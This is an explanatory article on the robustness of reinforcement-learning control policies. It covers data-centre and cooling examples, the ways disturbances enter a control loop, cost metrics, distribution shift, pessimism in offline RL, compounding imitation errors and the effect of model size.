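# Robustness of reinforcement-learning policies in control systems

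## What is a learned control policy, and what does it mean for it to be robust?

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on that system. A thermostat, for example, heats a room when it is colder than the setting and stops when it is not. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from data. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a policy by shifting it towards actions that have led to high rewards. Such a policy is robust if a specified feature of its performance holds across a specified range of conditions that differ from the ones its designers assumed. Nobody can test a claim of robustness without knowing both the feature and the range.

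### The feedback loop

Control systems work in a loop. Sensors measure the plant, which is the physical or computing system being controlled. The policy maps the measurements to an action, actuators carry it out, the plant responds, and the sensors measure it again. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) illustrates the loop with the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments. Sensors in the gaps detect when neighbouring segments slip out of line, and three pistons behind each segment push it back. Wind gusts and temperature changes keep disturbing the mirror, as does gravity, which pulls on it from a different angle as the telescope turns.

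A data centre that adjusts its power use every hour has the same structure. Li, Yang and Ren (2022), in *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, simulated one on a small local grid with wind and solar power. Each hour the grid is short of energy by an amount y, and the data centre cuts its consumption by x by turning off idle servers, postponing or relocating work, or letting the rooms run warmer. The first cost, for the mismatch left on the grid, is half the squared difference between x and y. The second, for changing the data centre's settings, is five times the squared change in x since the previous hour. The policy must choose x from this hour's shortage before the next hour's is known, and the costs add up over a 24-hour episode.

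The example is simplified but plausible. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that sets hourly limits on delay-tolerant computing across Google's data centres, with tighter limits when the local grid is likely to be emitting more carbon. The system uses day-ahead forecasts and conventional optimisation, not reinforcement learning. Grid operators and utilities also pay large customers to cut load on request. *PowerSlider* (2026) describes one such programme, run by the utility PG&E, which gives customers 15 to 30 minutes' notice to cut their load to at least 15% below peak demand, for up to six hours at a time and at most ten times a month. Because these events are rare, a policy has few examples to learn from.

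### Decisions, rewards and training

Reinforcement learning usually models the loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state given only the present state and action. For the data centre, the state would hold the current shortage, the hour, the weather and the previous hour's cut, which is included because changing the cut costs money. The action would be the new cut, and the reward would be the negative of the hour's cost.

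The return is the total reward over an episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. If the process has no natural end, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average over all the outcomes the transition probabilities allow.

A training algorithm can let the policy act in the real plant or a simulator, then make actions that preceded high returns more likely. It can also learn from a fixed log of past states, actions and rewards, without new experiments. In either case, it may first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them, or it may improve the policy directly.

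*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that controlled the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the system took in 50 sensor values and set 12 controls, and its reward was the negative of the energy used. Neural networks trained on past operation predicted the energy use and likely temperatures for about 100,000 candidate actions. The software discarded candidates predicted to break a limit and usually chose the one with the best energy score among the rest. Engineers retrained the networks daily. In live tests that alternated days with the existing rule-based controller, the system saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

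Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked in a commercial data centre, where operators would not tolerate overheating for the sake of training and where simulators matched the real rooms poorly. They therefore trained from records alone, and saved 14–21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments without breaking a safety limit. The records came from cautious conventional controllers, so they covered only a narrow part of what the equipment could do. (Google's own data-centre cooling is a murkier case. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it as reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes that it is.)

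The MDP is also an idealisation. Luo and colleagues note that their 50 sensor values may not contain everything that determines what happens next, although the field calls such a list a "state".

### Where disturbances enter

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, sorts disturbances by where they enter the control loop. Observations can be wrong, as when a power meter drifts, or missing. Actions can change on the way to the equipment, as when a valve sticks. The change can also be deliberate. In the cooling trials, the building-management system could alter an unsafe command before passing it on. The plant's dynamics can differ from those in training, so that the same command in the same state has a different effect. For example, new servers might give off more heat.

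Timing can be wrong even when every number is correct. A policy may act on an hour-old reading, or its command may arrive late. Rewards can also be wrong, for instance when a faulty meter under-reports energy use. A policy does not use the reward after training ends, so these errors do harm during training, or the next day if engineers retrain daily. Finally, the meaning of a scene can change through different lighting, a new distracting object, or a goal in another place. These changes matter most for robots with cameras.

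An earlier survey, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses four categories instead of these six: observations, actions, and two kinds of change in the plant, which are altered transition probabilities and external forces. The extra categories in *RobustRLlib*, especially timing, cover faults that a designer working only from the MDP could easily overlook.

How a disturbance behaves matters as much as where it enters. It may be random, drawn from some distribution each time; fixed, like a meter that always reads 2% low; or adversarial, chosen within permitted limits to make the policy do as badly as possible. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) distinguishes natural corruption of data from malicious tampering, but an adversary in the sense used here is often a calculation that finds the worst case, not a person.

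In the data-centre example, the cost depends heavily on how the meter errors vary over time. Suppose the shortage is constant, every meter error has the same size e, and the policy cuts whatever the meter reads. A fixed error costs e²/2 an hour, all from mismatch. If the error is plus or minus e at random, the cut also keeps changing, and the expected cost rises to 10.5e². An adversary would flip the sign every hour, raising the cost to 20.5e². The limit on each error, called the perturbation budget, is the same in all three cases, yet the adversary's errors cost 41 times as much as the fixed error. This ranking is specific to the example, and a fixed error in the plant itself can be worse than any of these.

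### Four ways to score a policy

Average cost is the expected cost over the distribution of inputs that the policy receives. Tail cost is the level that costs exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. Chen and colleagues define worst-case return as the policy's lowest expected return across a set of possible plants. This measure still averages over random variation within each plant.

The competitive ratio compares a policy with perfect hindsight. Li and colleagues define it, for a policy π and an input sequence s, as

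CR(π) = the largest value, over all feasible s, of cost(π, s) / cost(π*, s),

where π* is the best plan that anyone could make with the whole sequence known in advance. A ratio of 1 would mean matching that plan every time. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) uses the same definition, alongside a second common measure, dynamic regret, which looks at the difference in cost where the competitive ratio looks at the quotient. Li and colleagues also use a tail version of the ratio, its value at a high percentile of cases.

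These measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders. The table gives invented daily costs for a hundred days.

| | Days | Best possible | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Little wind or sun | 9 | 40 | 44 | 56 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 1 | 10 | 100 | 16 |
| **Average cost** | | 12.70 | 14.86 | 18.70 |
| **Highest cost** | | 40 | 100 | 56 |
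| **95th-percentile ratio to best possible** | | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| **Highest ratio to best possible** | | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.6 |

The learned policy is about a fifth cheaper on average but has by far the worst single day. The 95th percentile does not show this, because that day lies beyond it. The conventional controller's costliest day is a calm, dark one on which even perfect hindsight would have cost 40. Its cost is highest relative to perfect hindsight on the unfamiliar day, when more of the cost was avoidable. The ranking by average cost also depends on how common unfamiliar days are. If there were six in the hundred instead of one, with fewer ordinary days to match, the conventional controller would have the lower average cost.

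In a simulation, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network as a learned optimiser, a model that outputs decisions directly in place of a hand-designed algorithm. They trained it on data from the first two months of 2015 and tested it on data from the last nine. The network had a much lower average cost than the best conventional algorithm, but its worst ratio was high. The conventional algorithm had a worst ratio close to the theoretical minimum and a very large average cost. Training a model for a low average cost does not rule out poor performance on rare inputs. The worst ratio over nine months of test days is also only a lower bound on the competitive ratio, which is defined over every feasible day, including those that never occurred.

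The same caution applies to the cooling trials. Savings of 9% or 14% are averages over the weather and workloads of the trial period. Two thousand hours without a violation is good evidence about similar conditions, but weak evidence about a heatwave or pump failure that did not occur during that period.

### Robust to what?

Control engineers dealt with a version of this problem long before neural networks. No mathematical model matches a physical system, or plant, exactly, so they design for a set of plants and check which properties hold for all of them. As Doyle and colleagues define it, robustness "requires a controller, a set of plants, and some characteristic of the system." The characteristic might be stability, which roughly means that errors die away, or a limit on how far the output strays from its target.

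Calling a controller robust is informative only if the range of conditions is specified. Suppose a controller measures the gap between the reduction in power use that the grid operator requests and the reduction achieved, and each hour orders a correction of 0.8 times the gap. If the equipment delivers k times the correction ordered, the next gap is (1 − 0.8k) times the last. With k = 1, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each hour. With k = 2, the correction overshoots, but the gap still shrinks to 60% of its size. With k = 3, the gap grows by 40% an hour. The controller is therefore robust for k between 0.5 and 2, but not for k between 0.5 and 3.

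If the reading is one hour old, the gap still dies away with k = 1, but more slowly. With k = 2 and the same delay, the gap swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts, even though the controller could handle either fault alone. Doyle and colleagues warn of the same problem with two classical safety measures, gain margin and phase margin. Gain margin is how much the strength of the plant's response can change before the loop becomes unstable, and phase margin is how much its timing can shift. Even when both margins are large, small simultaneous changes in strength and timing can make the loop unstable.

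For some sets of plants, there is an exact condition for stability. Engineers specify how large the relative error in their model may be at each frequency, then multiply it by the strength of the closed loop's response to its target signal at that frequency. Doyle and colleagues prove that the loop is stable for every plant in the set if the product stays below 1 at every frequency. If it reaches 1 at any frequency, some plant in the set makes the loop unstable. Their proof is for linear systems, which a neural-network policy generally is not, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning* also defines robustness with respect to specific uncertainties. Worst-case planning, which optimises a policy for the least favourable plant in a set, likewise requires the set to be specified first.

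A small uncertainty set may leave out the real plant, while a larger one may force the designer to accept a more cautious controller that performs worse on the more likely plants. According to a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analysis assumes that the actual plant belongs to the set. No proof about the controller can establish that assumption, so engineers have to justify it with measurements and their knowledge of the equipment.

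## Why can a policy fitted to past data fail on rare or unfamiliar inputs?

Unlike robust control, which starts from a stated set of plants, training on past data usually starts only with recorded cases and a cost function supplied by the designer. The training procedure adjusts the policy until its average cost over those cases is low. A rare recorded case has little influence on the resulting policy, and nothing in the procedure limits the cost of a case missing from the records.

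### Training for the average

Li and colleagues describe two ways to train a learned optimiser for problems like the data centre's. In both, a neural network takes the current shortage and its own previous action each hour of the episode and outputs the next action. Engineers can run a conventional algorithm on historical days and adjust the network until its actions come close to the algorithm's, or they can let the network act through each historical day and adjust it to lower the total cost directly. After training, the network applies the same fixed function to every new day.

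The second method looks for the network settings W that minimise

(1/N) × [cost(h_W, s₁) + … + cost(h_W, s_N)],

where h_W is the policy with those settings and s₁ to s_N are the recorded days. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. As Anderson and colleagues point out, it takes the data as they are and makes no allowance for variations in them.

In the earlier example of a hundred invented days, the learned policy's cost was 1 higher than necessary on each of the 90 ordinary days and 90 higher on the one unfamiliar day. Each of these excesses adds 0.9 to the average. Cutting the unfamiliar day's cost from 100 to 10 therefore counts no more in training than cutting each ordinary day's cost from 11 to 10. The records may also miss the unfamiliar pattern. If it has a 1% chance of occurring each day, independently of other days, 59 days of records have a 55% chance of containing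 no example, and the pattern then has zero weight in training.

Rare cases are hard to learn from even when the records contain them. A training procedure uses a batch of samples to estimate how to adjust the network, and Liu and Feng (2022) analyse the variance of this estimate in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*. They assume that ordinary driving carries no information about safety on average, so its contributions cancel out but still add noise. If safety-critical events make up a fraction p of the samples, the variance is at least 1/p times what it would be if only those events counted. When p is one in a million, the same precision takes a million times as many samples. The calculation also assumes that critical and ordinary samples contribute equally large terms, which Liu and Feng consider most realistic early in training. Training on critical events alone would reduce the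 noise, but somebody has to identify them, including near misses as well as crashes, because the network needs to learn from both.

### Four sources of error

Li and colleagues list several reasons why a learned optimiser does badly on some inputs: the inputs may come from a different distribution from the training examples, the model may have too little capacity, its weights may be poorly trained, and it may generalise imperfectly from the examples. To separate these causes, suppose that the data centre's best cut equals the shortage up to 8 units and stays at 8 after that, because deeper cuts would turn off servers that customers need. A designer fits the rule "cut = w × shortage", in which w is the only adjustable number.

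If the records are few and noisy, the error from finite data might make the best-fitting w 1.05 instead of 1. If the procedure stops too early, this imperfect training might leave w at 0.9 even though 1 fits the data better. If the records include shortages of both 6 and 12, the model lacks the capacity to fit them because no single w is right for both.

If every recorded shortage is below 8, then w = 1 fits the records perfectly. But when a shortage of 12 occurs, which is an example of distribution shift, the rule sets a cut of 12, which is 4 too many. A more flexible model could represent the bend at 8, but the training procedure could not determine its location from these records.

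The four errors mix in real systems, so separating them requires an experiment that holds some of them fixed. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, ran one on LASSO, a standard technique for recovering a signal with few non-zero parts from noisy measurements. Their solver improves its answer over a fixed number of steps and learns only the step sizes. They trained the step sizes to minimise the average loss, the gap between the final answer's objective value and the best possible value. They then tested them on familiar problems and on problems with stronger signals.

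| Steps | Mean loss, familiar problems | Median loss, shifted problems | Mean loss, shifted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 16.2 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 5,440 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 6,040,000 |

As the solver takes more steps, its loss on the typical shifted problem keeps falling, but the mean loss rises sharply because on some problems each step moves it further from the answer. With 15 steps, a tenth of the shifted problems had losses above 4 million. When Ranjan and colleagues trained 15 step sizes to withstand a range of nearby distributions, the mean loss was 0.82 on shifted problems and only 0.09 on familiar ones, so limited capacity cannot be the cause. A conventional method that tests each step before accepting it had lower losses, 0.33 on shifted problems and 0.01 on familiar ones, but used 20–30% more computation.

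In a second test, on logistic regression, the shift made the functions more sharply curved, so step sizes suited to the training problems could overshoot. The average-trained solver reached a 1% tolerance on 100% of familiar problems but only 38% of shifted ones, while a solver designed for the worst case reached it on all problems in both sets. On familiar problems, however, the average-trained solver did better at a tighter tolerance of 0.01%, meeting it in 74% of cases, compared with 10% for the worst-case solver. Many controllers contain a solver of this kind, although the solver is not itself a control policy. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (Sambharya, Bok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at each sampling instant, often within milliseconds.

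### What a given action error costs

Whatever the source of an error, it reaches the plant as a wrong action. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on what such errors can cost. Let x̃_t be the policy's action at step t, and x*_t the action in the best plan in hindsight, π*. They call the policy's actions ρ-accurate on an input s if

‖x̃₁ − x*₁‖² + … + ‖x̃_T − x*_T‖² ≤ ρ × cost(π*, s),

that is, if the total squared action error is at most ρ times the optimal cost. Over all inputs on which this holds, the competitive ratio is

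CR ≥ 1 + (m + 2α)ρ/2.

The constants m and α measure how sharply the two costs curve. Moving an action a distance d from the minimum of the hourly cost raises that cost by at least md²/2, and changing the action by d from one step to the next adds a cost of at least αd²/2. For the data centre, the hourly cost is half the squared mismatch, so m = 1, and the cost of changing the action is five times the squared change, so α = 10.

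To prove the bound, Li and colleagues start from the best plan and alter only its first action, by a distance d. That action appears in three terms: the first hour's mismatch, the change from the previous setting, and the change to the second hour's setting. Because the plan is optimal, the slopes of the three terms cancel at x*₁, which leaves only their curvature. The total therefore rises by at least (m/2 + α/2 + α/2)d². Spending the whole error allowance on this one action means setting d² to ρ times the optimal cost, and dividing by the optimal cost gives the bound. (The argument needs room to move the action that far, and an optimum that is not pressed against a limit.)

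For the data centre, the bound on the ratio of the policy's cost to the best plan's cost is 1 + 10.5ρ, or 2.05 at ρ = 0.1. If the best plan for a day costs 100, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to a total squared error of 10. A single cut that is wrong by about 3.2 units produces that much error, and the bound then allows a cost of up to 205. On an easy day whose best plan costs 5, the same mistake gives ρ = 2 and raises the bound to 22.

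Errors within the allowance can give a lower or higher ratio than this, depending on how they vary over time, as with the meter errors earlier. At ρ = 0.1, a constant offset over a 24-hour day gives a ratio of 1.07, while an error that changes sign every hour gives 2.99. The bound is not an upper limit on the ratio, which Li and colleagues note can be arbitrarily large even for a small ρ if the hourly cost can curve without limit.

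### How feedback multiplies an error

In the data-centre model, a wrong cut affects the cost of that hour and the next, and then its effect is over. In most plants a wrong action also moves the plant to a different state, from which the policy must then act. Suppose that each step leaves a fraction a of the old deviation from the intended path and adds a constant new error e. Starting from no deviation, the total after t steps is

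e(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) = e(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

Suppose a policy makes an error e at every step, and the system's deviation from its intended path, initially zero, becomes a times its previous value plus e. If a = 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10e. If a = 1.05, it reaches about 209e after 50 steps and 2,610e after 100. A test that feeds the policy recorded states and checks each action separately would measure the same error, e, in both cases, because the policy's errors don't affect its later inputs. Accumulated errors can also cause distribution shift. Anderson and colleagues describe this problem in behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Because the copy is only approximate, it ends up in states that the expert never visited.

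The factor a depends on the policy as well as the plant, so a stable plant does not guarantee that errors stay small. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. The proof uses pairs of plants that cannot be distinguished from the expert data, each with its own expert that stabilises that plant but destabilises the other.

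In a one-dimensional example, a plant left alone multiplies any deviation by 0.9 at each step, and an expert's corrections lower that factor to 0.75. In a second plant, the same corrections push the wrong way and raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.05, so deviations grow. If the expert's records contain almost no deviations, a learner cannot tell from them which plant is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in either plant, but it would not copy the expert.

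The theorem applies to any method that learns only from the expert's records, including offline reinforcement learning, provided that the policy is smooth and either deterministic or subject to noise that does not depend on the state. It does not always hold for more complex policies. In a simulation of a difficult stable plant, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates its actions by a more elaborate random process, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Yet applying no control, or random control, eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant may be unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth from expert records alone. Ordinary cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path, because the records then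 include examples of how to correct a deviation.

### Values for actions nobody tried

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains from a fixed log, aims to do better than the people or controllers that produced the log. To do so it has to judge actions that they rarely or never took. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, meaning the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. They learn it by repeatedly moving Q(s, a) towards

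r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where r is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state. The search for the highest value includes actions that are absent from the log.

Suppose operators always ran a cooling system's fans at 60–80% of full speed. In some state, a speed of 70% has a true value of 10, and the network's estimate is about right. A speed of 30% would overheat the room and has a true value of 2. But slower fans always saved energy in the log, so a network that extends this trend might estimate the value of 30% at 13. The policy then selects 30%, and the inflated estimate also raises the estimates for every state that leads to this one. In live training, a single trial would expose the mistake, but training on a fixed log includes no such trial.

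Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. If ten untried actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will be too high by about 3.1 on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error.

The usual remedy is pessimism, in which the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each value estimate and picks the action with the highest reduced value. The penalty is large where the log has few examples and small where it has many. With a penalty of 5 at 30% fan speed and 0.5 at 70%, the values become 8 and 9.5, so the policy stays at 70%. In Chi and colleagues' algorithm, the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve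 it. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) use a similar lower bound on the value to choose which actions enter the value updates during training, and report that this improves other offline methods on standard benchmarks.

Pessimism comes with a guarantee. Chi and colleagues define a mismatch coefficient, C*, as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy would visit a pair and how often the log contains it. To come within ε of the best possible return, the pessimistic algorithm needs about

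S × C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

records, where S is the number of states, and no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case. The log has to cover only what the best policy would do, not every possible action. But if the best policy would take some action 10% of the time and the log contains it 0.1% of the time, C* is at least 100. If the log never contains it, C* is infinite. The theorem also assumes a finite list of states, independent records, and a plant that behaves in use as it did in the log.

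Penalizing a policy for choosing poorly recorded actions can make it miss better options. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a policy avoids poorly recorded regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high." Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The log contains only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the policy never tries the other. If the other arm pays out 90% of the time, the policy collects about 50 payouts in 100 pulls instead of about 90. Ni and colleagues instead train a policy with a memory on many models that are all consistent with the log. This policy briefly tries the unknown arm and keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little when the unknown arm is worse.

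Across 33 benchmark datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones and achieved the best results to date on seven. It did best where the logged behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality with moderate coverage. A few bad pulls on a slot machine do little harm, but trying an unknown action in a cooling system could overheat the servers. A pessimistic policy has an advantage there because it avoids untried actions.

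Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than how it is distributed across situations. For a robot arm that reaches for targets in a circle around it, reaching right is the same task as reaching left, rotated. If the log contains mostly targets on the left, the penalties will be higher on the right, although the task is no harder there. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that mild but uneven pessimism of this kind can generalise worse than heavy pessimism applied symmetrically. They recommend training the policy to give matching actions in matching situations, and experiments with two standard offline methods on a simulated reaching task support this advice. It helps only when the designer knows the symmetry.

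### Would more data solve the problem?

With more records of the same kind, the sampling error of an average typically falls with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many records cut it to a tenth. Rare patterns also become more likely to appear. The chance that a one-in-a-hundred day is missing falls from 55% in two months of records to under 3% in a year. But such days still have only about 1% of the weight in the average. Sambharya and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for learned optimisers hold with high probability for problems drawn independently from the training distribution, but performance on any one problem can still be arbitrarily poor. In control, each problem also follows from the last, so the problems are not independent.

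More data of the same kind does not help a model that is too small, and it gives no information about shortages above 8 or fan speeds of 30%. Filling those gaps requires records of different conditions and actions. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment by Yarats and colleagues in which ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, trained on logs from deliberately varied exploration, outperformed algorithms designed for offline use. Such varied data can be difficult to collect because it means running the plant outside its normal range, which the operators of the commercial data centre that Zhan and colleagues studied would not have tolerated.

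Even plentiful, varied data may not be enough for long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using logs of 1 million to 1 billion steps. To minimise other difficulties, the researchers gave the policies exact states instead of images, used logs that covered the tasks broadly, and chose test goals that did not require generalising beyond the logs. All four methods still failed completely at the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the logs grew. Enlarging the network 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

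Park and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how many offline methods, including two of these four, learn values. Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state, so errors add up. They tested this on an artificial task with up to 4,096 states in a row, where one wrong choice sends the policy back to the start. One algorithm updated each value using the value of the next state, and another used the value of the state 64 steps ahead. Both fitted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and its performance fell faster as the task grew longer.

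The same reasoning explains why Ni and colleagues let their models simulate hundreds of steps before relying on a value estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate carries 95% of its full weight after 5 simulated steps but under 8% after 256. Errors in the simulated steps can build up instead, so Ni and colleagues stop a simulation when the models disagree too much. On the robot tasks, methods that shortened the chain made much better use of the extra data. Only one approach, which also split each task into subgoals, made real progress on all four tasks, and it did not master them all even with a billion steps of data.

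## Does a larger model make a policy more robust?

A larger network can represent more policies, so it can remove errors caused by limited capacity, but it does not by itself remove errors caused by unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the best action for an input y is |y| and the policy is a straight line, a + by. If every training input lies between 0 and 1, the policy fits them exactly with a = 0 and b = 1. At y = −1, however, it gives −1 when the best action is 1.

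If the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is the constant 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1. More data of this kind will not reduce that error. Training for the worst case will not help either, because every straight line is wrong by at least 1/2 somewhere in the range.

Two ReLU units remove this limit. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the policy ReLU(y) + w × ReLU(−y) equals |y| when w = 1. But the training data only cover y between 0 and 1, where the second unit outputs zero. Every value of w therefore fits the data equally well, and training that only reduces the error on these data does not change w. If w started at −1, the policy is still the same straight line, with the same error of 2 at y = −1.

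### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

There is a theoretical reason to expect small models to be more sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, each with d input values. Fitting the examples at all takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L no larger than some fixed constant, takes roughly nd. In between, L must be at least of the order of

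√(nd/p).

With 10,000 examples of 50 sensor values each, a model with 10,000 parameters has an L of order 7 or more, and only a model with about 500,000 parameters can bring it down to order 1. (These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

The proof is a counting argument. For a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so for one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². This rearranges to the bound above.

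The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the labels contain noise, that the model fits the labels more closely than the noise level, and that its parameters are not astronomically large. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of the input is close to its average almost everywhere. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the conclusion does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. It still applies if a large network is trained and its behaviour is then copied into a small one.

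Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and get a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order √(n/p) for n data points and p parameters. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d), where d is the input dimension, which a larger model cannot lower. Intuitively, n points in a bounded space must lie close together, and a function that fits different noisy labels at neighbouring points must be steep. For a million records of a plant with four state variables, this bound is of order 32. Control problems often combine few variables with long records, so this limit may matter more there than in image recognition.

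Neither result carries over directly to a policy in a feedback loop. Both are lower bounds, so they show that a small model must be sensitive, but they don't show that training will make a large one smooth. Records from a control system are not independent examples. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect reward rather than to fit noisy labels, although the networks that estimate values do fit noisy targets.

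A smoother policy can also be a worse controller and less robust to measurement errors. Suppose a plant multiplies any deviation by 1.2 at each step, the policy subtracts k times the measured deviation, and each measurement can be wrong by up to e. The policy's Lipschitz constant is k, so a smaller k makes the policy smoother. With k = 0.1, the deviation grows without limit. With k = 0.3, measurement errors can push the plant up to 3e from its target, and with k = 1.2 only up to 1.2e.

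### Larger networks and ordinary return

Policy networks in reinforcement learning have usually had two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones to steer simulated robots to commanded goals. Their algorithm learns which goals a given state and action lead towards. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time spent near the goal by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. The improvement often came in jumps. For example, the humanoid walked with a 16-layer network but fell or threw itself towards the goal with a 4-layer one.

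These gains are in ordinary return, but two further tests used unfamiliar inputs. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot in a maze only on goals up to 3 units from its starting point, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest of these, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest.

The second test, like the absolute-value example, separated the effect of capacity from the effect of data. One network collected experience, while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting themselves. When the collector was deep and explored widely, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both learners did about equally badly, because extra capacity could not make up for states missing from the data. Depth also gave little benefit when Wang and colleagues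 trained on fixed logs, where 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

Wang and colleagues found that extra depth did not improve results, or made them worse, with more common algorithms, which learn each value from the estimate for the next state. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same for policies that work from images. The return of standard networks fell as they became deeper, and fell further when they also became wider. Changing the architecture reversed this. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to training targets that keep changing, combined with architectures that pass the training signal poorly from layer to layer.

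For real robots, the best evidence that a larger policy is more robust comes from motion tracking, in which a humanoid copies recorded human movements. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) enlarged a policy from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters and tested it in simulation on 7,016 clips showing kinds of movement absent from training. The failure rate fell from 2.0% to 0.4%. In a different simulator, the controller failed on 1.5% of the same clips. They compared sizes only in the first simulator, so the comparison does not show whether the larger policy also copes better with a change in the physics.

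### Losing the ability to learn

Even a network with enough parameters can become unable to use them. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the data that the network must fit, and over time the network often gets worse at adjusting. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One symptom is a growing number of units that hardly respond to any input.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by adding a random offset to each of the network's current outputs, briefly training the network to match these new targets, and calculating the fraction of the error that the training removes. For example, plasticity is 0.8 if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but only 0.2 if a later test with the same number of steps reduces it from 0.5 to 0.4.

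Sensor noise could make this loss of plasticity more harmful. Random errors average out if every sample counts equally, but a network that stops adjusting early gives too much weight to its first noisy samples. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested this mechanism only indirectly, through its prediction that methods for preserving plasticity should help more as noise increases. They trained policies for three simulated walking and running tasks with different amounts of noise in the observations or actions.

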